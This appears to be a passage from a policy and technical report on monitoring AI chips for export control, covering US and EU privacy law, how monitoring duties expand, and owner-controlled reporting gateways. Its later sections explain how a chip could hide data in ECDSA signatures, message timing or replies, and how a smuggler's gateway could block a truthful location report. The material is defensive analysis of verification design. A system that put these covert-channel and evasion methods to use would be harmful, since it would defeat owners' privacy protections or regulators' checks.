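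The company would have a much weaker case against disclosed monitoring. An owner who installs Fleet Intelligence and enrols its machines has authorised the software to collect the data described in the documentation. If Nvidia secretly collected something else, the owner could argue that Nvidia had exceeded its permission, though the outcome might depend on the contract. The law also rules out civil claims for the negligent design of hardware, software or firmware, so an owner could not use it to sue a chipmaker just because a badly designed location check had let an intruder in.

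The statute offers even less protection against the American government, because it does not prohibit "lawfully authorized" investigative, protective or intelligence activity by American agencies. An official who broke into a server without legal authority would not qualify for this exception, but a check that Congress had required probably would. When a customer rents the chips, the cloud company can also usually authorise access to its machines without asking the customer.

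### When location tracking becomes a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court has applied it to location tracking. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), officers put a GPS device on a car without a valid warrant and tracked its movements for 28 days. The court held that this was a search because the officers had physically intruded on private property to gather information.

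A location function is harder to challenge if the manufacturer installs it before sale. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), drug agents hid a radio beeper in a can of ether, with the seller's consent, before the buyers collected it. The court held that the installation and sale did not violate the buyers' rights, but that using the beeper without a warrant to learn what was inside a private home did. An owner who knowingly buys a chip with a location function looks more like the buyers in *Karo* than the driver in *Jones*. An owner would have a stronger claim if agents opened servers it already possessed and hid trackers inside.

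In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained 127 days of location records from a man's phone company without a warrant. Courts had usually held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they share with a business, but the Supreme Court refused to apply this rule to the phone records. A phone goes almost everywhere with its owner, so its past locations can reveal the owner's family, political and religious life.

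The reasoning in *Carpenter* applies poorly to AI chips. A data-centre GPU may stay in the same rack for years, and its location reveals little about anyone's private life. The court also said that its decision did not question ordinary business records that incidentally reveal location, and did not address information collected for foreign affairs and national security. If American officials asked Nvidia for its Fleet Intelligence records, they could rely on both limits.

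Collecting detailed activity data might count as a search. In 2018, a federal appeals court held that an Illinois city conducted a search when it recorded residents' electricity use every 15 minutes, because the readings could show what people were doing at home. The court found the search reasonable, partly because the city was not looking for evidence of crimes, but said that shorter intervals or easier access for police might change the result. Fleet Intelligence sends readings every minute, and Commerce would use chip-monitoring data for enforcement. But data centres are businesses, and courts give businesses less privacy than households.

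American companies may do better by challenging how officials obtain records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand. It held that a hotel must be able to seek a neutral decision-maker's review of a demand before being punished for refusing. Nvidia or an American cloud company could make the same argument if Commerce demanded customer records under the Act. Their customers would have a weaker claim, because the records belong to the company.

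The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so Nvidia does not need a warrant to collect data from its customers under its own commercial rules. But a court may treat a company as the government's agent if officials require or strongly encourage the collection. An American chip owner could make this argument more easily if the law required monitoring.

Most owners covered by the Act could not rely on these cases. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents. In 2020, the Court stated more broadly that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. A Malaysian cloud company with no American operations would therefore have almost no constitutional claim, while an American company with a data centre in Malaysia would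 have some. Owners inside the United States would have the strongest protection, but the Act's main requirement would not cover their chips.

### The EU Data Act

European law gives some foreign cloud companies a protection that the US Constitution does not. The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers non-personal data such as a chip's serial number or power use. Article 32 requires cloud companies to take adequate measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining such data held in the EU if access would conflict with EU or member state law.

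Suppose Commerce ordered a French cloud company to hand over a list of its GPUs and the customers using them. If the order conflicted with French or EU law, for instance by revealing protected trade secrets, the company could comply if an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, allowed it. Without one, the company could comply only if the American legal system required officials to give reasons for the demand, show that it was proportionate and make it specific, perhaps by connecting it to a suspected offence. An American court would also have to be able to review the company's objection and take account of its interests under EU law.

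A demand for one suspected smuggler's records might meet these conditions, but a standing order to report every chip probably would not. The exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act could further weaken Commerce's case, because it limits the court review that Article 32 requires. Even when a transfer is lawful, the cloud company may provide only the minimum data needed to answer the request. It must tell the affected customer first, unless secrecy is necessary for law enforcement.

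The June text partly addresses this conflict. Commerce would have to explain how its rules would work in countries whose laws protect data privacy or keep data within their borders, and provide "flexibility" where those laws called for it. For example, it could accept an on-site audit in France instead of regular data transfers, but it would not have to exempt French companies.

Article 32 also has large gaps. It covers only data that cloud providers hold in the EU, so it would not protect a European carmaker that runs its own GPUs or a cloud company that keeps all its data in Malaysia. A French company that enrols in Fleet Intelligence may lose much of the protection by sending its records to Nvidia. If Nvidia stores them in the United States, American officials can ask Nvidia for them, and Article 32's limits no longer apply. The French company is therefore better placed to object before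 it enrols its machines than after it has sent the first records.

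## How could a limited monitoring duty grow?

A monitoring duty can grow in four ways. It can cover more chips or more people, for example if a rule for exported chips is extended to chips sold at home. It can require more data, such as utilisation figures as well as location. Officials can put data they already hold to new uses, such as passing a smuggling investigator's records to a tax authority. A duty to report can also turn into a power to stop the chip. Critics call all of these mission creep, but owners would notice some more easily than others. An owner who installs a new version of a monitoring program can check what it collects, but would see no change on site if officials put old data to a new use.

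### When one step makes the next more likely

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh examined when a decision that someone supports makes others more likely to later make a decision that the person opposes. One way this can happen is that the first decision makes the second cheaper. Suppose a city installs street cameras but does not store the pictures. Once it has paid for the cameras and wiring, storage and face recognition cost little extra, and council members who would have rejected the whole system because of its cost may vote to add them.

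Some invented figures show how this could work for chips. Suppose a location-checking system costs $100 million, and officials build it because they think its data are worth $120 million. They value reports on the chips' activity at only $60 million. Without the location system, activity reports would need their own system, costing perhaps $110 million, and officials would reject them. With the location system in place, activity reports might cost only another $10 million, so officials would accept them. The chips' owners would then have less privacy, even though nobody had changed their mind about privacy.

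Volokh also describes mechanisms that don't depend on money. People may take an existing law as evidence that the practice is acceptable, or overlook a series of small changes. A law that is easy to evade can create demand for a stricter one. This last mechanism matters for AI chips because a location check cannot reveal who is renting the chip.

A slippery-slope argument is sound only if the first step raises the probability of the second. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability of the harmful second step after the first, *p*<sub>0</sub> is its probability without the first, and *H* is the harm it would do, the first step adds an expected harm of

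(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) × *H*

If compulsory chip licences had a 10 per cent chance of becoming law without location checks and a 15 per cent chance with them, only the extra five percentage points would count against the checks. Critics must also show that the expected harm from this increase outweighs the benefits of the checks, and that legislators could not easily block the licences. Location checks can even make licences less likely, since a modest duty may satisfy lawmakers who would otherwise demand a harsher one.

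### How Fleet Intelligence became compulsory

Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, is the best available test of how a limited duty could grow, because its terms changed within a year. In December 2025, Nvidia presented it as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that would help data centres find overheating and failing parts. The announcement did not mention smuggling or export controls. By its general release in May 2026, the service monitored Nvidia's CPUs as well as its GPUs, according to Nvidia. In early November, Nvidia reportedly made enrolment a condition of official partnership in Southeast Asia. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, so that customers could verify "the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

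| | December 2025 | 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Keep GPUs healthy and efficient | Combat smuggling and diversion |
| Consent | The customer chooses whether to install it | Nvidia requires it of neoclouds outside the United States |
| Recipient | The customer, through a service that Nvidia hosts | Also the Commerce Department, through audits |
| Data fields | Usage, configuration and errors | No new fields announced |
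| Remote control | None, because the tool only reads data | No new power announced |

The purpose may have changed less than Nvidia's public statements suggest. In December 2025, TRT World cited people familiar with the technology who said the location feature was meant to help prevent smuggling. If they were right, Nvidia planned this use from the start and left it out of the announcement. A customer who enrolled to monitor overheating would then have had as much reason to feel misled as if Nvidia had added the purpose later.

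It is also unclear what the new recipient will see. Nvidia's wording suggests that customers will prove where their chips are, but Nvidia has not explained how it will verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). An auditor might receive only a confirmation that the chips are in Malaysia, or it might receive the full records behind that confirmation. Nvidia has also created a global intelligence team that it says will "engage stakeholders in the Intelligence and National Security community". The team will help assess risks involving customers, so a customer might reasonably ask whether the team can use Fleet Intelligence records.

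Nvidia could receive more data without adding new measurements to its telemetry. In December 2025 it called the telemetry "customer managed and customizable", but if customers required to use it must leave every group of measurements on, Nvidia will learn more about them than about many of those who volunteer. An audit of identity and location would not need the detailed activity counters, so Nvidia could let the customers under the requirement keep those counters off.

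Nvidia has not announced any way to disable chips through the tool. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted that the original version could help Nvidia discover smuggled GPUs in China but not switch them off. Nvidia does have commercial power, because it can refuse to sell more chips to a company that does not enrol. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped its customers get approval for GPUs. He also complained that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

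Fleet Intelligence therefore grew in coverage and use. This was easy because the software was free and already in use, so Nvidia could announce the requirement without first building anything. But Nvidia acted because it was under pressure. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive on 12 November over a scandal and returned 11 days later, and Congress was about to question him about smuggling. Nvidia would probably have offered some concession even without the tool, perhaps more site inspections, so the tool probably affected the form of the concession more than the decision to make one.

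The requirement could also have made stricter rules less likely. A Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, suggested that the requirement might address some of the lawmakers' concerns. Three days after Nvidia's announcement, however, congressional leaders had all agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the defence bill, though the announcement may have softened the final text.

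### From where a chip is to who uses it

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim rule on remote access that extended its controls from the location of chips to their use. The rule responded to Chinese companies that lawfully rented chips in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries.

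Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s. TechCrunch put it at about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A large Chinese developer would easily exceed it, but a small company renting a few dozen chips would not.

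The rule covers more people than earlier controls because it places duties on data-centre operators as well as exporters. It also applies to chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Malaysia bought chips for local customers and later rented enough of them to a Chinese company, it would need a licence for this new use. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get one.

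BIS also requires suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data centre refuses to provide this information. The rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as well. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt only if the exports appear in monthly reports that list the parties, their parent companies, the products and the quantities.

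Companies can comply with the rule using contracts and customer records, so no chip has to report anything. The rule is weak evidence that hardware monitoring leads to wider control, since BIS widened its control without it. But the rule could increase demand for hardware monitoring, because an inspector who doubts a data centre's customer list might want a record of each customer's computing use. Fleet Intelligence already gathers activity data, and Nvidia could probably add a field for the customer's name through a software update. That would be a clear case of Volokh's argument that a first step can make the second cheaper.

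The legal basis of the rule is also disputed. BIS calls it "a logical extension of existing controls", but it had previously told companies that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", the American export regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's authority. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it this power, but issued the rule before Congress had passed the bill. Nvidia wants Congress to give the rule explicit legal authority.

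BIS also maintains that restrictions from October 2023 already prohibited such rentals, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The 2023 text covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China and did not expressly mention rented computing. If BIS is right, companies that relied on its public guidance may have broken the law for years. Owners cannot prepare for a reinterpretation that also applies to past conduct, and the possibility of one weakens any promise that officials will use monitoring data only as the current rules allow.

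### Foster's plan for chips that need a licence

Representative Bill Foster says he wants to move from reporting to enforcement. Infobae reports that he plans to introduce a bill next year that would require licences for advanced processors, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. The Israeli news site ynet, in *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, describes the check as a condition for operating the chip at all. If the two reports describe different designs, ynet's version would be much stricter, because a chip barred only from connecting might still be useful on its own.

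His reason is that the Chip Security Act would help officials find diverted chips but not disable them. If location checks revealed 20,000 smuggled chips in China and nobody could disable them, support for compulsory licences would probably grow. If the checks instead deterred most smugglers, Congress might see less need for licences. Nobody can yet say which effect would be stronger.

Critics have good reason to cite Foster's plan, because he is a sponsor of the tracking bill and is already preparing the next step. But the plan does not show that tracking gave him the idea, because he already wanted both measures when he spoke to Reuters in May 2025, months before Nvidia revealed its monitoring software. Lau and colleagues report that Foster's party, the Democrats, won majorities in both chambers in November 2026. That could help his bill, although support for location checks does not guarantee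 support for a licence system.

Location checks would provide only part of what a licence system needs. Both need a secure way to identify each chip, and both could use the same servers and update channel. A licence system would also need circuits or firmware that could reliably stop a chip from running without a valid licence, and someone to issue the licences. A crude version, in which a chip stopped working when it detected that it was in China, would be much cheaper to add to an existing location check than licences that meter every calculation.

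### What happened to CALEA

The American monitoring duty created by the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) grew over a decade. Congress passed the Act in 1994 to make telephone companies build networks that police could tap with legal authority. The Act excluded "information services", and the House committee's report on the bill listed internet service providers among those excluded.

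In 2004, the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to extend the duty. The FCC did so in 2005, applying CALEA to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. It relied on a clause that let it cover services that had replaced "a substantial portion" of local telephone service. Congress never voted on the extension, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2006, with one judge dissenting on broadband.

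The technical requirements grew too. The Act restricted when police could obtain a caller's location, but the FCC required mobile networks to be able to report which antenna handled the beginning and end of a call. An appeals court upheld this requirement in 2000 but rejected the FCC's requirements for four other capabilities the FBI had wanted. Two years later, the FCC reconsidered those four and required them again.

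Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department could extend its location-check duty to similar products without another vote in Congress, as the FCC did when it extended CALEA to broadband. A location check reveals far less than a CALEA interception, which gives police access to private conversations. But police need legal authority for each interception, while location checks could apply to every covered chip all the time, including those whose owners nobody suspects.

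Extending CALEA to broadband is also a poor example of a cheaper second step, since providers had to change their own networks to comply. The extension is better explained by callers moving to the internet and police wanting to keep the access they already had. Chip controls have followed the same pattern, as regulators turned to rented computing after Chinese companies started using it. Critics trying to anticipate the next extension should therefore look at how people evade the current rule as well as what else the monitoring system could do at little cost.

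### Use against dissidents, rivals and domestic developers

Opponents also fear that governments will use chip monitoring against people who have nothing to do with smuggling. Licences would be more dangerous than location checks, which would be of little use against individual dissidents because they are unlikely to own data-centre GPUs. If an opposition news site relied on a translation model run by a small cloud company, a government that controlled the company's chip licences could refuse to renew them until the company dropped the site. It could put the same pressure on an AI developer whose model gave unwelcome answers about the president.

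Officials could use activity records to favour one company over another. If they told a friendly developer that its rival had just finished a large training run, that developer could hurry its own product to market. This would require only data that Fleet Intelligence already collects and someone willing to pass them on, not a kill switch.

The Chip Security Act applies to exports, but it could also affect American developers. A manufacturer may find it cheaper to put the same function in every chip than to make a separate version for the home market. If Congress later wanted to monitor domestic data centres, the hardware would already be there. CNAS presents having it in place as an advantage in an emergency, while a developer who distrusts the government will see it as the main danger.

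Other governments could also use an American monitoring tool. Fleet Intelligence lets customers generate reports on their GPUs, and an authoritarian state could order every cloud company on its territory to hand over those reports. Governments can also collect such information without the tool. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. That requirement is not sinister, but it shows that the US government is not the only one that wants to know where the chips are.

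These dangers are still predictions, because nobody has documented a government using AI-chip monitoring in these ways. But political leaders can influence Nvidia, the company that would hold much of the data. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's board said on 17 November 2026 that it did not intend to bring Huang back, then reversed itself within a week after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed its directors. That pressure concerned who ran the company, so it does not show how Nvidia would respond to a demand for customer data.

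Chip suppliers may also influence the government. The *New York Times* reported that the Commerce Department handed its smuggling investigation of Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted Commerce officials. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. If a supplier could protect favoured customers in this way, monitoring would expose only owners without that protection.

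### When growth is ordinary regulation

Supporters can reply that governments often have to update laws when people find ways around them. If Congress restricts sales of AI chips to China and Chinese companies rent the same chips in Malaysia, an openly adopted rule on rentals serves the original aim. Critics who treat every such change as mission creep would keep legislators from fixing a law that doesn't work.

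This is a good answer to the charge of bad faith. CALEA's broadband extension was public, served the Act's original purpose and survived a court challenge. The remote-access rule is also clearly connected to the earlier controls, but its procedure was weaker. It took effect on 19 November 2026, before the public comment period closes on 19 January 2027, and companies had no warning of BIS's claims about 2023. Nvidia also announced its requirement publicly, but a private supplier does not have to consult its customers or let them appeal.

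A change made openly can still be harmful. Foster intends to put his licensing plan before Congress, the most democratic route any of these proposals has taken, but the plan would give outsiders more control over chips than the others would. Owners can reasonably object to what a power would allow, even if legislators adopt it properly.

Limits have sometimes held, even under strong pressure. CALEA does not require a phone company to decrypt messages when it lacks the key. The FBI, which had already won CALEA's extension to broadband, spent years warning that encrypted messaging was putting suspects out of its reach. But in October 2015 the Obama administration decided not to ask Congress for a law that would force companies to decrypt messages for investigators.

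Governments also withdraw controls. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers and restricted exports of some models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and rescinded it in November 2026. But the withdrawal reflected a new administration's preferences, and BIS used the same document to introduce the remote-access controls. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the defence package, could make future withdrawals harder by giving Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules.

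Legal limits on the use of American census data have not always held. Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records in 1942, during the Second World War. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson found in 2007 that the Census Bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area in 1943. Confidentiality returned after the war, and in 1982 the Supreme Court upheld the bureau's refusal to release even address lists to local governments that wanted to challenge their population counts. The bureau could hand over the names in 1943 because it already had them. A chip-monitoring agency that kept only the country where each chip was located would have much less to disclose if Congress removed its limits in a crisis.

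## How can the owner control what the chip reports?

An owner can control a chip's reports by routing every outgoing message through their own computer, which reads each message and either forwards or blocks it. This arrangement, called owner-controlled reporting, prevents the chip from sending data to its maker or another outside party without the owner's permission (unauthorised phoning home). Owners can restrict the content of reports to as little as a single yes or no. They are much less free to send nothing, because a regulator looking for smuggled chips has good reason to suspect chips that don't report.

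### Where the principles come from

Most of the principles come from three works. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a system for checking whether large training runs follow agreed rules. *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, January 2024) applies similar ideas to export controls. O'Gara and colleagues listed privacy protections in 2025.

| | Shavit | CNAS | O'Gara and colleagues |
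|---|---|---|---|
| Owner consent | The system needs the owner's continuing consent, but refusal suggests guilt | The user makes claims that others can check; a licence can penalise refusal of a legally required check | Disclosure "ideally" needs the owner's or operator's knowledge and consent |
| Outbound communication | Records stay on the chip until inspection, or go to a central server | No secret monitoring or back doors | Any new channel must be highly secure; rules enforced on the chip could replace some reports |
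| Confidentiality | The owner keeps the data, and checks take place on isolated computers | A trusted execution environment vouches for a claim without exposing sensitive data | An auditor can test a model without extracting its weights |
| Minimal disclosure | The verifier learns whether a run complied | Claims cover specific facts, such as the amount of computation | Only "highly specified data", shared with as few people as possible |

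In Shavit's system, the chip's firmware interrupts the work at random moments and copies the model weights in the chip's memory to the owner's own storage. The chip keeps only a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An inspector can later ask for the copy and check that it matches the hash. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the next copy was due could swap in harmless weights beforehand.

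Nothing needs to leave the site before the inspection, but Shavit also describes a version that gives the owner much less control. In that version, the chip signs each hash, sends it to a server the verifier trusts, and cannot resume work until the server acknowledges receipt. The owner could still block the message, but doing so would halt the training run.

Shavit calls the framework "fundamentally non-coercive" and compares it to arms-control treaties, which states join by choice. Shavit also describes a refusal to cooperate as "an indication of guilt", as it would be in a financial audit. Owners could at first leave some of their chips out of the framework, and governments would then use their leverage to bring in more of them.

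The local rules that O'Gara and colleagues suggest would also protect confidentiality, because a chip that blocks forbidden work has less need to report on permitted work. However, the owner would have to accept a chip that can block work.

### One question and one answer

Suppose a cloud company in Johor, Malaysia, owns 5,000 AI chips, and the US government wants to know whether they are still outside China. The company lets the chips reach the internet only through a gateway, a small computer that it programs itself. Without the gateway, the company would have to take the chipmaker's word that it receives no data from the chips.

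Each chip first works out roughly where it is by sending timed challenges to landmarks, and compares the results with an agreed map. The exchange with the verifier then has four steps:

1. The verifier sends a question from an agreed list, such as "Are you within the permitted region?", together with a fresh random number and its own signature. The gateway checks the signature, so strangers cannot question the chip.
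2. The chip fills in a fixed form with its device number, the question's number, the random number and a single bit, 1 for yes or 0 for no. It signs the form.
3. The gateway reads the form. It already knows every field except the answer, so it can reject a message that contains even one extra byte. It then forwards the form, or blocks it if the owner prefers not to reply.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the chip's public key and confirms that the random number is the one it sent.

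The owner can withhold a "no" but cannot change it to a "yes", because the change would invalidate the signature. The gateway must be able to read the form, so the chip should not encrypt it for the verifier. If the messages need encryption on the internet, the gateway can encrypt them after reading them.

The owner also needs to restrict what the verifier can ask. If the verifier could redraw the permitted region each time, ten yes-or-no answers could narrow the chip's possible location to about a thousandth of the original area, or roughly 320 square kilometres in a country the size of Malaysia. The agreed list should therefore fix the region and limit how often the verifier can ask.

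One yes-or-no answer a day adds up to 365 bits a year for each chip. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence exports data every minute, which would come to about 840 million bits a year if each export contained 50 numbers of 32 bits each. More importantly, the owner can understand what a yes or no discloses. Predicting what someone could infer from a year of power readings is much harder, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised AI training from a few seconds of ordinary measurements.

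Enrolling in Fleet Intelligence gives the owner part of this control, but the agent then sends data automatically, and nobody reads it first.

Even a one-bit answer shows which chip replied and when. The company could reveal less by having the chips combine their answers into one statement, such as "all 5,000 are within the region". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar combined claims about training, for example that a model used less than a certain amount of computation. The verifier would lose some detail, since one missing chip could turn the whole answer into a "no" without showing which chip it was.

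### Why nobody can review a timed message

A compliance officer could take hours to approve the yes-or-no answer, but the timing measurements behind it have to pass through the gateway quickly. Each millisecond that the gateway adds to a round trip widens the distance limit by 100 kilometres at fibre speed, or by 150 kilometres if the verifier uses the speed of light in a vacuum. At fibre speed, an automatic check lasting a tenth of a millisecond would add only 10 kilometres, while a person who took 30 seconds to read the message would add 3 million kilometres, far more than any distance on Earth.

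Subtracting a standard allowance for the gateway's delay would not help, because a smuggler's gateway could take less time than the allowance. A smuggler's chip could likewise take less time than an allowance for processing.

The delay matters more the closer the chip is to China. Johor is nearly 2,000 kilometres from the nearest part of China, so a gateway that adds 2 milliseconds does little harm. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, and the same delay there could make it impossible to rule out that the chip is in China. O'Gara and colleagues note that regulators could respond to slow replies by assuming the worst, so an honest owner near the border might have to choose between inspecting its traffic properly and passing the check.

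The best solution is to separate the timed messages from the statement about location. The timed messages contain only a random number and a signature, and the gateway checks them automatically under rules the owner has approved in advance. A person can then review the statement before it leaves.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a similar separation. Its protocol keeps the evidence needed for a location check in a small record, apart from most of its timing data. The record lists each landmark, whether it responded, the delay, and a hash of the response. A verifier can use the delays to reject any claimed location that would require a signal to travel faster than light.

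The underlying measurements disclose more than a yes or no, but they help when something goes wrong. Of the 169 measurement probes that responded in the paper's test, one reported an impossibly short round trip because its registered location was wrong. The method compared that probe with the others and discarded it. If a mistake of this kind led a chip to answer "no", nobody could find the error from the one-bit answer alone. An owner should therefore store the measurements on site and release them only if there is a dispute.

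### Hidden messages in a signature

A gateway can read every field of the form and still miss information hidden in the signature. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered this problem while working on arms control. As he recounts in *The History of Subliminal Channels* (1998), in 1978 the US government was considering a way to show the Soviet Union how many of 1,000 silos held missiles without showing which ones. The messages would have needed digital signatures that the Soviets could check and the Americans could not forge. Simmons's laboratory realised that the signatures could carry a hidden message through what he called a subliminal channel, and that ten bits would be enough to identify one silo in 1,000.

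The method works because many signature schemes use a new random number each time, so the same message has a huge number of valid signatures. A malicious chip could sign the same form repeatedly, about 1,000 times on average, until the last ten bits of the signature matched ten bits of a secret. The form would be correct and the signature valid, so both would pass the gateway's checks.

The leak is much larger if the recipient knows the chip's private key. In ECDSA, a widely used scheme, the chip chooses a secret random number *k* and calculates part of the signature as

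*s* = *k*<sup>−1</sup>(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*

where *h* is the hash of the message, *d* is the private key, *r* is another part of the signature, which depends on *k*, and *n* is a fixed public number. Someone who knows *d* can rearrange the formula to recover *k*:

*k* = *s*<sup>−1</sup>(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*

The chip could therefore use *k* itself as the hidden message, disguised to look random. With a common key size, it could leak about 256 bits in one reply. That is enough to reveal the encryption key that protects an AI model, though only a tiny fraction of the model itself. This risk is one reason to generate the private key inside the chip, as O'Gara and colleagues recommend, so that the manufacturer never has a copy. The owner would still have to trust that the chip had not revealed the private key.

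Unique signatures close this channel because each message has only one valid signature under a given public key. If the chip changed even one bit of the signature to hide data, the signature would fail the gateway's check. RSA signatures with a full-domain hash are unique if the key is properly formed, and so are BLS signatures. A scheme that is only deterministic does not provide the same protection. The chip is supposed to derive *k* from the message by a fixed rule, but the gateway cannot tell whether it did, because other values of *k* also produce valid signatures.

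A chip could also leak information through the length and timing of its messages. By choosing among 16 slightly different delays, for example, it could leak four bits with each reply. Fixing the length of messages and having the gateway release them at fixed times would remove both channels. But in a timed location check, the gateway would have to hold every message until the slowest normal reply had arrived, which would increase the maximum distance the check allows.

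One channel would remain, because the chip could leak one bit per question by replying or not. With one question a day, it could leak a 256-bit key in less than a year, but it would have to miss about half its replies, and the owner would probably investigate.

The verifier's random number could also hide a message, such as a command that activates a secret function. The gateway can prevent this by hashing the verifier's number with one of its own and passing only the result to the chip. If the gateway also sends its own number to the verifier, the verifier can repeat the hash and confirm that the reply is new.

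These measures protect only the reporting channel. The chip might have other ways to send data, and ruling those out depends on who can examine its hardware and firmware.

### Proving compliance without revealing the work

An owner can easily answer a yes-or-no question about a chip's location without revealing more. Questions about training are harder, because the evidence may include the developer's data and methods. A cryptographic commitment can help. The owner hashes a value together with a secret random number and gives the verifier the hash. The verifier cannot work out the value from the hash, and the owner cannot later claim that the value was different. The random number prevents the verifier from finding the value by hashing likely guesses until one matches.

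Commitments can also prevent a chip from hiding data in the random numbers it sends to landmarks. The chip first commits to its own number, then the gateway supplies a second, and the chip combines the two. The chip therefore cannot choose the result, and the owner cannot get a landmark's reply early by predicting it.

In Shavit's system, the owner commits to a full record of each training run, including the data, settings and intermediate weights. The owner and verifier later take the record to a small cluster of computers they both trust, which has no outside connection. The cluster checks the record against the earlier hashes, repeats a few randomly chosen segments of training, and tests whether the resulting weights are close to those recorded. The verifier learns whether the record is genuine and whether the run followed the rules, but never sees the data.

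Researchers have forged records that passed early versions of this protocol's test, and no known version is both efficient and provably secure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes the protocol as still requiring research and development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that records kept by the chips themselves would give the clearest view of how an owner uses them, but warns of unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including suppliers that one side does not trust. On cost, Shavit suggests that developers would accept a 1 per cent increase in the cost of training much more readily than a 20 per cent increase.

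A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a shared cluster. It proves mathematically that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Suppose a developer has committed to a total of 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the legal threshold is 10<sup>26</sup>. The developer could prove that the committed total is below the threshold without revealing the total. Such a proof can be smaller than a kilobyte with *Bulletproofs*, a method Bünz and colleagues published in 2018.

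The proof shows only that the number in the envelope is below the threshold. A dishonest developer could have put a false number there. To connect the number to the real training run, the verifier must either trust the chips' own meters or demand a proof of the training itself.

Relying on the meters would take little computation. Each chip would sign its total and give it only to the owner. The owner's computer would then prove that it held valid signatures on totals whose sum was below the threshold. Frigo and Shelat, in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (2024), produced a zero-knowledge proof for one signature in about 60 milliseconds. At that speed, proving the signatures from 5,000 chips would take about five minutes. Because the owner's computer generates the proof, the chip cannot leak information through the proof's random components. But the verifier would have to trust that the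 owner had not tampered with the meters or left some chips out.

A proof of the training itself would avoid relying on the meters, but producing one still takes too much computation to be practical for large models. Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in 2024 that proving a single training step took about 15 minutes for an image model with 10 million parameters. Proofs of inference are further along. In 2025, Xie and colleagues reported in *zkPyTorch* that one processor core could prove the output of Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in about 150 seconds per token, or fragment of text.

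Generating one such token takes roughly 1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations. If each training operation took as long to prove, one core would need about 30 billion years to prove a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a million cores would need 30,000 years. Faster hardware and better methods will shorten this time, but they would have to shorten it by many orders of magnitude to be practical.

This overhead helps explain why so many proposals depend on secure hardware. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) notes that trusted execution environments avoid the performance limits of zero-knowledge proofs but require trust in the manufacturer. For now, zero-knowledge proofs can hide what a chip's meter recorded, but they are not a practical replacement for the meter in the largest training runs.

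### When the owner says nothing

The gateway that protects an honest company would also protect a smuggler, who could use it to block a truthful "no" from a chip in Shenzhen. The verifier would then receive nothing, just as it would if a cable broke at a data centre in Johor, so it couldn't distinguish smuggling from a fault by the missing reply alone.

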